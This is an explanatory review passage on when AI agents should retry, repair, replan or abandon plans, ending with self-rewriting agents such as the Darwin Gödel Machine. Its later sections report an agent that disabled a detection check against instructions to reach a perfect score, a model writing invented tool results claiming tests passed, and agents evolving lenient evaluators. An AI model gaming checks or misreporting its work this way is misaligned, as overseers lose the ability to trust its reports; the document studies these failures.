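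In 500 cases, one thing became unavailable, and a valid revision existed for 375 of them. In the other 125, the traveller required a particular hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to report that the request could not be met. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had a solution. Yuan and colleagues ran the two methods that need a language model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. The table gives the Gemini results, with edits and preservation averaged over successful repairs.

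| | Single: success | Edits | Itinerary kept | Compound: success | Edits | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair (no language model) | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

For single disruptions, full replanning succeeded in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484. But full replanning changed between six and seven items where one change was enough. The traveller had already accepted the itinerary, so every unnecessary change is something else to check and perhaps rebook. The study does not measure this extra work or require anyone to approve the revision.

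Replanning might have kept much more of the old itinerary if the solver had looked for the valid itinerary closest to it. The methods also differed in their search limits and in the options they could consider, so the results are better evidence about these three programs than about the three general strategies.

The results also depended on the language model. With DeepSeek, full replanning repaired 90% of the fixable trips but recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible ones. Local editing with the same model repaired 85% and recognised all 125, so it scored higher overall.

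### Widening the repair only when necessary

IPyHOPPER treats an itinerary as a tree. The whole trip is at the top, tasks such as reaching a city or filling a day are below it, and individual bookings and visits are at the bottom. The program simulates the trip until it finds an action that can no longer happen, then looks for another way to carry out the task just above that action. If the result still doesn't work, it backtracks and revises a larger task higher in the tree.

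For example, if an airline cancels a morning flight, the program might first replace it with an afternoon one. If the traveller would then arrive too late for a museum visit, the program could revise the whole day. It would change the rest of the trip only if no version of that day worked. Ashby's argument for local restructuring applies here, since bookings outside the revised part don't change.

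However, the program may spend a long time trying small repairs when only a large one will work. In the compound cases, its median time was 2.3 seconds, but 12 of the 200 runs reached the 300-second limit without an answer, accounting for more than half of its 22 failures. Full replanning led by only eight cases, so a program that stopped trying small repairs sooner might have matched it.

The two methods also failed on mostly different trips. Both succeeded in 167 of the compound cases, full replanning alone succeeded in 19, and hierarchical repair alone in 11. An agent that tried hierarchical repair first, and replanned from scratch only when that failed, would have fixed 197 of the 200. It would have made fewer than three edits per trip on average, against nine for full replanning. But it would need a reliable way to check each repair, and the traveller would sometimes have to wait five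 minutes.

Local editing could not switch to a larger repair when small edits failed. With Gemini, it fixed 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups had different itineraries, so the extra disruption may not explain the whole drop. In the compound cases, local editing with Gemini used about 68,000 tokens per trip, while full replanning used about 1,600.

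### Agents that repeat what has failed

When a small repair fails, IPyHOPPER's search procedure makes it try a larger one. A language-model agent usually has to recognise the failure itself, and may try the same repair again.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. The agents divided each task into subgoals, then tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and following links. Most of the analysis used gpt-5-nano, with claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-flash-2.5 for comparison.

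In 10.4% of gpt-5-nano's failures, the agent had repeated the same action more than three times. Of all its actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page. When a subgoal kept failing, the agent could either continue from the last subgoal it had achieved or write a new plan. One round of continuing or replanning raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks that succeeded.

A better plan would not have prevented most of the failures, though. When Aghzal and colleagues gave gpt-5-nano plans based on human annotations, it still completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and the other two models completed 29.2% and 17.3%. An agent that keeps clicking the wrong button needs to correct its clicking, and it may make the same kind of mistake under a new plan.

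Replanning can also make subgoals easier to complete by leaving out steps the user wanted. After replanning, plans in a formal planning language omitted 14.5% of the steps in the human plan, up from 2.2%, though the agent may already have completed some of these. Subgoal completion therefore needs to be checked against the original task, which the study did by judging success separately.

Small language models may repeat a failed action partly because they have just seen it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), the probability that a model would choose a particular call from four possible actions rose from 0.06 before the call failed to 0.54 afterwards. The failed call was now in the model's context, where the model could copy it. Deleting the failure did not solve the problem, because it restored the context that had produced the call. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes that the context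 must change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call. A message that describes the failure without repeating the call would do this.

Reminders change how larger agents act, but they don't necessarily improve the result. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) monitored a coding agent for repeated calls and unproductive strategies while it worked on 90 software bugs. They compared four kinds of assistance with none, using three language models, in 1,350 runs. After a justified warning about an unproductive strategy, the agent made a real change in 61.6% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the setting. But its new approach was often no better than the one it had left, and it fixed about as many bugs as it did without help.

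### When to retry, change route or stop

Repeating a failed action is sometimes right. If a server is briefly overloaded, the same request may work a moment later. If the request contains an invalid value, the agent should correct the value, and if the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that agents can also retry too rarely. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion weights repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

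*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose between these responses. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools for jobs such as checking a share price or booking a flight. Each task appears once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 cases. A fault is either temporary or permanent, and it produces either an error message or a wrong result that looks normal. After a permanent fault, the agent has to find another route, or stop if there is none.

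The study tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. The table gives the average share of faults the agents recovered from after being warned in a prompt that tools might fail.

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible but wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The agents were good at retrying but much worse at changing their approach or stopping. They did worst when there was no explicit signal of a fault, because they tended to trust the result and continue. An outer loop triggered by error messages will not start in these cases.

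The warning helped a great deal, so the agents could recover from more faults than they did by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when there were no faults. When a tool failed temporarily with a visible error, the model completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it. For temporary faults that produced wrong results, the warning raised Gemini's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%.

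Larger models recovered only slightly better. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models are a small sample for such a trend, and they come from different developers and differ in much besides size.

Woo and colleagues improved recovery by changing how the agent receives an error. Their software leaves the failed call in the conversation and adds a message that describes the failure and recommends a response. On ToolMaze's visible errors, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which has 24 tasks. The message recommends the right action only if the software classifies the error correctly, so part of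 the decision to escalate has moved from the model to the software.

Even a justified retry can do damage if the first attempt succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that repeats a booking may then pay for two flights. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks the outside system's state before allowing a retry. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested.

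### Three revisions at most

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, put the change of approach in the agent's instructions. The agent first writes a plan that names the tool and the expected result for each step. After every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with the plan. If a call fails, the agent receives a prompt to diagnose the cause, name a completely different approach, and decide what partial answer it could give if no alternative exists. Before it answers, the agent checks its work against every requirement in the original request.

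The prompt for a new approach can appear at most three times in a task, because if three quite different approaches have failed, the information is probably out of reach. The best limit presumably depends on how many real alternatives a task offers.

The new approach must be completely different, but it replaces only part of the work. The agent keeps everything up to the first step that its results no longer support, and rewrites the rest. Given the same diagnosis, this scored 5.6 points higher than restarting from the original request. A competing method made broader revisions, which often fixed one part of a trip and broke another, for instance by improving a flight but leaving less time for an attraction.

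A plan may go wrong well before the error appears. Zhang and colleagues had a model resume failed travel plans from successive points to find the last one from which it could still succeed. Of the 20 cases they could classify, 14 became unrecoverable partway through and only two at the last step. Revising only the final answer would usually have been too late.

The next table compares PIVOT with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In one version of PIVOT, the agent judges its own work. In the other, it learns from the benchmark's scoring program which requirements it has missed, but not how to meet them. The comparison covers 120 travel tasks, scored on several criteria, and 120 shopping tasks, scored as right or wrong.

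| Model | Travel: ReAct | PIVOT, own judgement | PIVOT, told of misses | Shopping: ReAct | PIVOT, own judgement | PIVOT, told of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% | 39.8% | 39.9% | 10.8% | 20.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2% | 53.7% | 57.3% | 25.8% | 37.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.8% | 67.1% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.9% | 76.5% | 82.7% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 94.2% |
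| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |

PIVOT helped every model even when the agent judged itself. But in shopping, the agents gained far more when a scoring program told them which requirements they had missed. They overlooked many mistakes when checking their own work, but could usually correct the ones they knew about. The results with the scoring program are an upper limit, since an agent in ordinary use doesn't have one to consult.

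The final check, which compares the finished itinerary with the request, mattered more than any other stage. Without it, PIVOT's travel scores fell by an average of 13.3 points, and four of the five models did worse than with plain ReAct. Opus 4.6, for example, scored 76.4% instead of 86.0%.

PIVOT helped less on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. It raised Opus 4.6's score there from 57.0% to 64.8% when the agent judged itself. In many of the failures, the agent never found the evidence it needed. Repeating the search with the same tools returned the same results, and there was no faulty step to repair.

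## A threshold rule for repairing, replanning or giving up

PIVOT's limit of three revisions and IPyHOPPER's practice of trying the smallest repair first are rules of thumb. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) instead derives a threshold for how deep the damage to a plan can be before an agent should stop repairing it and either make a new plan or give up. The threshold depends on the resources that repairing and planning take, and on how much people and other agents rely on the plan staying the same.

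Maintenance engineers similarly repair a broken machine if the estimated cost is below some limit and otherwise replace it. But a new plan may inconvenience people by being different from the old one, which isn't a problem with a new machine. The steps of a plan also depend on one another, so a single failure can spread to other steps.

### Three payoffs and a price on change

Suppose an agent is organising a conference and has 30 steps left when the venue cancels. The agent can no longer confirm the booking, and steps such as ordering the catering and sending out directions depend on it. Tewari defines the *depth* of the damage, d, as the share of the remaining steps that are broken or depend, directly or indirectly, on a broken step. If 14 other steps depend on the booking step, 15 of the 30 are affected and d is 0.5.

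The agent can repair the plan, replace it, or abandon the goal. These options are worth

- repair: V − Δ(d) − c(d) − σnr(d)
- replan: V − C − σnR
- abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and n is the number of remaining steps. Repair takes c(d) in computing and delay, and replanning takes C. A repaired plan stays close to the old one, so it may be worse than a fresh plan by Δ(d). Repair changes a share r(d) of the steps, and replanning changes a share R. W is the value of the outside option, which could be handing the problem to a person, breaking the goal down differently, or stopping.

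The penalty σ applies to each changed step and represents the trouble that a revision causes other people and agents, such as speakers who have booked flights or a manager who has approved the schedule. The idea goes back to *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006), which introduced a measure of the distance between an old plan and its replacement. In one set of the paper's experiments, repair changed 8.9% of the old plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%.

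Tewari assumes that c, Δ and r all start at zero and grow with depth, and that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does. Leaving σ aside, repairing a completely broken plan is no better than starting again. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of repair over replanning:

C − c(d) − Δ(d) + σn[R − r(d)].

With no damage this is positive, because repair takes no work and replanning still does. It falls steadily as the damage deepens, so it can reach zero at only one depth, the threshold d*.

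### The threshold in numbers

Tewari's baseline has n = 30, V = 40 and C = 3. Repair reduces the payoff by 6d^1.2 directly and by 8d^1.5 through lost quality. Replanning changes 0.8 of the steps (24 of 30), and repair changes 0.25d. The table shows the resulting payoffs at three depths, with and without a penalty for change.

| Depth | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
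|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38.4 | 37 | 38.0 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 37 | 33.6 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 29.7 | 37 | 28.2 | 31 |

With no penalty for changing steps, the threshold is the depth at which 6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 = 3, or about 0.32. With a penalty of σ = 0.25 per changed step, it rises to about 0.65. The penalty has its largest effect between these two depths. At a depth of 0.5, the repaired plan is 2.4 units worse than a new one after accounting for computation, but it changes about 20 fewer steps. Repair is therefore better if each changed step burdens other people by more than 2.4/20, or 0.12 units.

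When σ reaches 11/16.5, or about 0.67, repair beats replanning even if every step is affected, but repair may still be worse than giving up. Suppose giving up is worth 30. Replanning is worth 37 − 24σ, which drops below 30 once σ passes 0.29. At σ = 0.4, the agent should repair up to a depth of about 0.66, give up beyond that, and never replan. A designer who raises σ to keep an agent's plans steady will also make it give up more often, which may be welcome if giving up means asking a person.

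The threshold also tends to rise with the size of the problem. A repair has to cover only the damaged region rather than everything that remains, so repairing saves more work on a large problem. Fox and colleagues found in earlier experiments that repair's advantage grew with problem size, and Tewari gives a condition that guarantees this growth.

### How far one broken step spreads

Two plans of the same length can suffer very different damage from the same fault. If every step is equally likely to break, a single break affects an average of

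1 + P/n

steps, where P is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a serial plan of 30 steps, each step depends on all the earlier ones, so P is 30 × 29/2, or 435, and the average is 15.5. If the plan consists of three independent chains of ten (say venue, speakers and publicity), P is only 135 and the average is 5.5.

The average depths are 0.52 and 0.18. At σ = 0 the threshold is 0.32, so the agent should replan at the first depth and repair at the second.

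An agent should base its choice on the actual break, though, not the average. In the serial plan, a break in any of the first 21 steps affects at least ten steps, so the agent should replan. If the break is in the last nine, it should repair the plan. In the three chains, only a break in the first step of a chain warrants replanning. At σ = 0.25, the agent should replan for a break in any of the first 11 steps of the serial plan, but for none in the parallel plan.

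These figures apply to faults the agent learns about in advance, such as through a cancellation notice. If the agent discovers a fault only when it tries the next step of a serial plan, the depth is 1, because everything left depends on that step. Checking later steps early is therefore more useful in a serial plan.

The count can also exaggerate the damage. If a nearby venue is free on the same dates, the agent can substitute it and leave most of the dependent steps as they are. Depth is then an upper limit on the damage that matters, and an agent that relied on depth alone would replan too often. Tewari's advice to prefer plans with parallel chains still holds, since a planner can calculate the average spread before any step is carried out.

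### When a new plan costs almost nothing

Language models are making it easier to produce new plans, which lowers the threshold. In the baseline with σ = 0, cutting the planning cost from 3 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.32 to 0.14. At a planning cost of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.024, which is less than one step in 30, so any damage is a reason to replan. But with σ = 0.25, the threshold stays at about 0.48 even when the planning cost is zero.

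Tewari concludes that once planning requires no resources, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. The exception is when small repairs also require no resources and lose no quality. An agent that replans a conference schedule at every disturbance isn't making a mistake by its own standard. Each new schedule may be slightly better than the last, but the speakers get a different time slot every morning. The agent's designer has to measure how much each revision changes the plan and penalize the agent for it.

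A penalty for revising a plan favours repair over replanning only if it grows with the number of changes. If a manager must spend an hour reviewing any revision, however small, that hour counts equally against repair and replanning, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller change. It does give the agent a reason to leave the plan alone or abandon the goal.

### When to leave a damaged plan alone

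So far the agent has had to respond to the damage. In Tewari's second model, disruptions can recur, and the agent can also continue with a plan that still works but has become less efficient.

A two-day version shows why carrying on can be best. Suppose the outdated plan costs θ extra per day, a revision costs κ, and a new disruption arrives tomorrow with probability p, leaving the plan in the same poor state whether or not the agent has revised it. A revision today saves θ today, and θ again tomorrow if no disruption arrives. It is worthwhile only if

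(2 − p)θ > κ.

If a revision costs 7, the agent should tolerate a loss of up to 4 a day when p is 25%. When p is 75%, it should tolerate up to 5.6, because a revised plan probably won't last. Frequent shocks made exploration less valuable to Posen and Levinthal's simulated firms for much the same reason.

The agent will therefore keep following a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari calls this *commitment hysteresis*. It resembles the margin that stops a supervisor from switching between two similar controllers. Some inaction is optimal whenever every revision has at least some minimum cost and the goal is still worth pursuing.

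Tewari has no proof that frequent disruptions always widen the range of inaction in the full model, where disruptions add up if the agent ignores them. In numerical solutions for 25 random sets of costs, the range widened in 22, did not change in two and narrowed in one.

### Patch debt

Repairs can also make a plan harder to follow. A conference schedule that an agent has patched five times may have a lunch break in the wrong building and two sessions with the same chair. Tewari calls the number of repairs since the last fresh plan *patch debt* and assumes that each repair adds to the cost of every later period.

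An invented example shows how this leads to rebuilding. Suppose one disruption arrives each week, a repair costs 1, a new plan costs 5, and each accumulated patch adds 0.5 to every following week's costs. If the agent makes a new plan at every mth revision and repairs the plan at the others, its average weekly cost is

4/m + 1 + 0.25(m − 1).

This comes to 5 if the agent always replans (m = 1), 2.83 at m = 3, 2.75 at m = 4 and 2.8 at m = 5. The best policy is therefore m = 4, which means three repairs and then a new plan. If the agent only made repairs, its costs would rise every week without limit, even though each repair would seem to cost much less than a new plan.

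Tewari proves that, as debt grows, the agent's preference can switch from repair to replanning but not back. If the penalty for debt levels off early enough, patching forever can be optimal. The proof also assumes that every patch makes the plan worse, which is false when a repair tidies it up.

Software offers some evidence that patches accumulate in this way. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 coding agents write programs and then repeatedly extend their own code as requirements grew, over 36 problems with 196 stages. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. The same was true of 53% of the human-written projects used for comparison, which also deteriorated more slowly. One agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding near-identical branches.

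The average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2 from the first to the last. Some of that increase must come from the programs being larger rather than from bad patches. Orlanski and colleagues didn't let the agents rebuild, so their results can't show when a rebuild would have been worthwhile. Telling the agents to avoid bad habits made their code cleaner at the start but had little effect on how fast it deteriorated.

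In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested fresh starts on short programming exercises. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their ability to fix their own code within two or three attempts, perhaps partly because they fixed the easy errors first. But when Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, its success rate often recovered.

Adnan and Kuhn timed each model's fresh start by how quickly its repairs lost their effect, and kept the total at six attempts. When they restarted after repairs had lost about 80% of their effect, all nine models solved more problems than with continuous repair, by 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Restarting earlier, at the 50% mark, helped seven of the nine. Most of the models were small and are now old, and Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart times using the same exercises they tested them on. The results still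 suggest that failed attempts hindered later ones, as patch debt would.

### When to measure the damage

An agent may know that something has gone wrong but not how deep the damage goes. It can pay to find out, for instance by checking every later step against the new situation, or it can act at once. Tewari values the diagnosis as

E[max(repair, fallback)] − max(E[repair], fallback),

where E is the average over the depths the agent thinks possible, and the fallback is the better of replanning and abandoning.

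In the baseline with σ = 0, suppose that depths of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely. Without a diagnosis, the agent should replan, which is worth 37, because repair is worth only 36.5 on average. With a diagnosis, it would repair in the shallow case, which is worth 38.4, and replan in the deep case, which is worth 37. The average is then 37.7, so the diagnosis is worth about 0.7.

A diagnosis is valuable when the agent doesn't know which side of the threshold the damage is on. If the possible depths are 0.5 and 0.8, the agent should replan either way, so a diagnosis doesn't help. Always replanning is then a sensible policy, although Fritz and McIlraith observed in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* that the usual practice of aborting and replanning was often unnecessary. At σ = 0.25, the agent should repair at both 0.2 and 0.5, so a diagnosis doesn't help there either.

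This calculation assumes that the diagnosis reveals the true depth. The diagnosis was often wrong in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, where Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch a coding agent and predict whether it would fail. When this monitor raised an alarm, the agent started again without its earlier conversation. In one version it started from scratch, and in the other it received its old edits as an unverified patch, which it could inspect, apply or discard.

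At the most sensitive setting used for restarts, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, including 80 that would have succeeded. The table shows what happened next, with the reported percentages converted into numbers of runs.

| | Failing runs rescued (of 114) | Successful runs lost (of 80) | Overall success | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 66.6% | – |
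| Restart from nothing | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18% |
| Restart with old edits on offer | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 44% |

Restarting from scratch lost almost as many successes as it gained. Offering the agent the old edits when it restarted rescued more failing runs and protected most of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake. The edits helped more when they were complete. The restart lost about 19% of the wrongly stopped runs when the monitor cut the agent off immediately, compared with 9% when the monitor let the agent finish the change it was making.

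Restarting with the old edits available falls between Tewari's two options, repair and replanning. The agent reasons afresh, as in replanning, but can keep any or all of the old work. When a diagnosis is unreliable, this limits the damage from a false alarm and makes the threshold between repair and replanning less important.

### Assumed costs and a loose match with experiments

Tewari tested the results with a separate program that worked from the basic payoffs. The program compared repair and replanning at 401 depths in each of 3,946 randomly generated cases, about 1.6 million comparisons, and found no exception to the threshold rule. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the test did not check whether the costs of real agents behave as assumed.

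A language model may use about the same number of tokens for a small repair as for a large one, so the computation needed may hardly grow with the depth of the repair. The loss of quality is also hard to measure, because a developer has to repair and replan after the same disruption and compare the results. Using the same penalty for every step treats moving the conference to another city as no more disruptive than swapping two emails. A designer could give each step its own penalty, but would have to find out who relies on that step.

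Tewari compared the theory only loosely with experiments, using Yuan and colleagues' travel benchmark. Full replanning outperformed hierarchical repair there only on trips with several disruptions and with the strongest language model. This fits the theory's prediction that replanning will win when damage is deep and planning is good. But Tewari placed the results on the theory's diagram by judgement and fitted no costs to the data, so the comparison was unlikely to contradict the theory. Hierarchical repair's timeouts may also explain part of replanning's lead on those trips.

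No deployed agent has run with the rule in Tewari's paper. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI, and discloses in the paper that he or she may hold investments whose value its themes could affect. This possible conflict of interest bears more on the choice of assumptions than on the derivation, because readers can check the algebra. The baseline figures are best read as an illustration of how the costs interact, and a developer would need to replace all of them before using the threshold.

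### Stopping when the checker is unreliable

Tewari's agent detects when its plan is broken, but a language model that checks and repairs its own answers may misjudge them. It may reject a correct answer and then introduce an error while repairing it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop such a loop.

Let b be the probability that the current answer is right, f the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and h the chance that it harms a right one. One more repair changes the probability of being right by

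(1 − b)f − bh,

so the agent should stop once b reaches f/(f + h). In a favourable test with mathematics problems, f was 0.423 and h was 0.020, which puts the stopping point at about 95%. In a stress test, where the repairer received a corrupted copy of each problem, f was 0.320 and h was 0.786, and the stopping point fell to 29%. An agent that was 60% sure of its answer should have continued in the first test and stopped in the second.

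To estimate b, the agent checks each answer eight times and allows for the checker's known error rates. In the stress test, 70% of first answers were right, and the checker accepted 82% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. If the checker's errors are independent, a first answer that passes five of eight checks has a 75% chance of being right, and one that passes four has only a 27% chance. The agent should therefore keep an answer that passes five checks and repair one that passes four.

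In one case from the stress test, a correct answer of $75 passed only four checks. The repairer's copy of the problem gave a billing interval of 17 minutes instead of 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which was wrong but passed six checks.

The next table gives the share of final answers that were right. The fallback in the last column keeps the old answer unless a new one passes at least five more of the eight checks than the old one.

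| Test | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the rule's 60.6-point gain over making five repairs, shown in the second row. This is a weak comparison because making five repairs badly hurt performance. The rule beat making no repairs by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The test where repair helped is more informative, because the rule captured most of the benefit.

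The rule failed with Llama because its checker accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. This made the estimates of the checker's errors so poor that the agent continued when it should have stopped. The fallback doesn't use those estimates and avoided the collapse, but it also missed some good repairs in the favourable test. A better checker helps the agent decide when to stop, but it doesn't make the repairs safer. In another test with a much more accurate checker, five compulsory repairs still cut the share of right answers from 72.7% to 9.7%.

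Both rules compare one more repair with the alternatives, and the agent needs to know only which option is better, not by exactly how much. Wu and colleagues' agent can't replan, and it faces no penalty for changing an answer. Tewari's agent is penalized for changes but has no checker that might mislead it. An agent that revises a plan other people rely on, using checks it can't fully trust, would need parts of both rules.

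Wu and colleagues' rule also needs up to 300 earlier repairs with known outcomes to estimate f and h, and the estimates stay accurate only while the repairer behaves as it did in those repairs. In a test where the corruption began at the third round, the best policy was to stop after two repairs, which got 86.7% of answers right. The rule got 69.3% because its estimates came from the first round, before the corruption began.

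## AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

Wu and colleagues' agents started each new problem with the same program. Some newer agents can rewrite their program, including the instructions, tools and code that controls when the language model is called. These changes carry over to every later task.

The idea is older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real AI systems, because even an extra testing tool may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of each new version.

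### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

The machine starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the machine picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

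Unlike Ashby's homeostat, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change in every round, whether or not the current agent is failing. Its archive protects against premature restructuring, because a bad change doesn't erase the version it came from.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. One useful change let the agent edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best solution. Twice in the best agent's lineage, an agent scored lower than its parent. When the researchers removed the archive, each agent had to build on the latest working version, and one poor change made later progress harder.

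The improvements also helped with another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. However, the scores used to pick the best agent can overstate its ability, because the highest of many scores on a small test is likely to be partly due to luck. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%.

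The agents could change their strategy but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The researchers ran everything in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and monitored the changes, but nobody had to approve a change before the machine tested it and built on it.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text when its context grew long. In one case it wrote that all the tests had passed, although it had run none.

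To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the highest possible average score was 2.

In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, after earlier versions had tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another got a perfect score after two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

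The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents and found that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code wasn't enough because the score depended on markers that the agent produced, so developers also have to protect the data a measure uses.

Disabling the check is a different risk from poor tuning because it gives the agent a high score. The outer loop therefore keeps the agent and is more likely to use it as a parent, whereas it would move away from a badly tuned agent with a low score. The fault remains but no longer produces an error signal, as with the faulty sensor in Ashby's control of aim.

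Selecting the top scorer can also make a rare cheat likely to win. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of defeating the check and earning a perfect score. The chance that at least one of 80 changes does so is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. If one does, and no honest agent has a perfect score, the top scorer will be a cheat.

### The successors of 2026

Later systems score much higher. The best results listed in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) are 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, from a system that used a newer Qwen model. Much of the difference may come from the model, so these scores don't show that the newer system is better at improving itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between variants instead of one agent's attempt at one task.

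The most important extension expands what an agent may rewrite. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people turned test logs into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this routine editable too, so an agent could also improve how it improves itself.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original, with its score rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did better outside coding, where its typical best agent correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people.

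The researchers then tested whether the improvement routine worked on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the routine fixed for 50 rounds. The median gain in accuracy was zero with the original routine and 62 percentage points with one that had evolved on other tasks, even though the grading agent started from the original code. Transferring only the evolved task-solving code produced a gain of 10 points. This is good evidence that the agents had learned something general about improving programs, but part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the original agent failed to do.

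One agent's notes on the paper-review task show that it over-corrected. Version 55 accepted 25% of the papers and was right 63% of the time. Version 64 accepted 53% and was right 61% of the time. Version 66 accepted 94%, and accuracy fell to 52%. The agent noted the mistake, wrote stricter criteria and set a target of rejecting 55% to 65% of papers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluation outside the agents' control, partly for safety. Similarly, the agents in *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improve other programs and rewrite one another, while a fixed function scores the programs they produce.

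The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), drops this restriction and evolves the evaluators along with the agents. There is good reason to do this, since a fixed test may stop being useful as agents improve. But a rising score could then mean that the agents are better or that the evaluators are more lenient. To tell the difference, an overseer would need another test that neither the agents nor the evaluators could change.

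### Losing safety without touching the test

An agent can also become less safe while getting better at its intended task, if its score doesn't measure safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this *misevolution* in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied changes to agents' models, memories, tools and workflows that happened without an attacker steering them.

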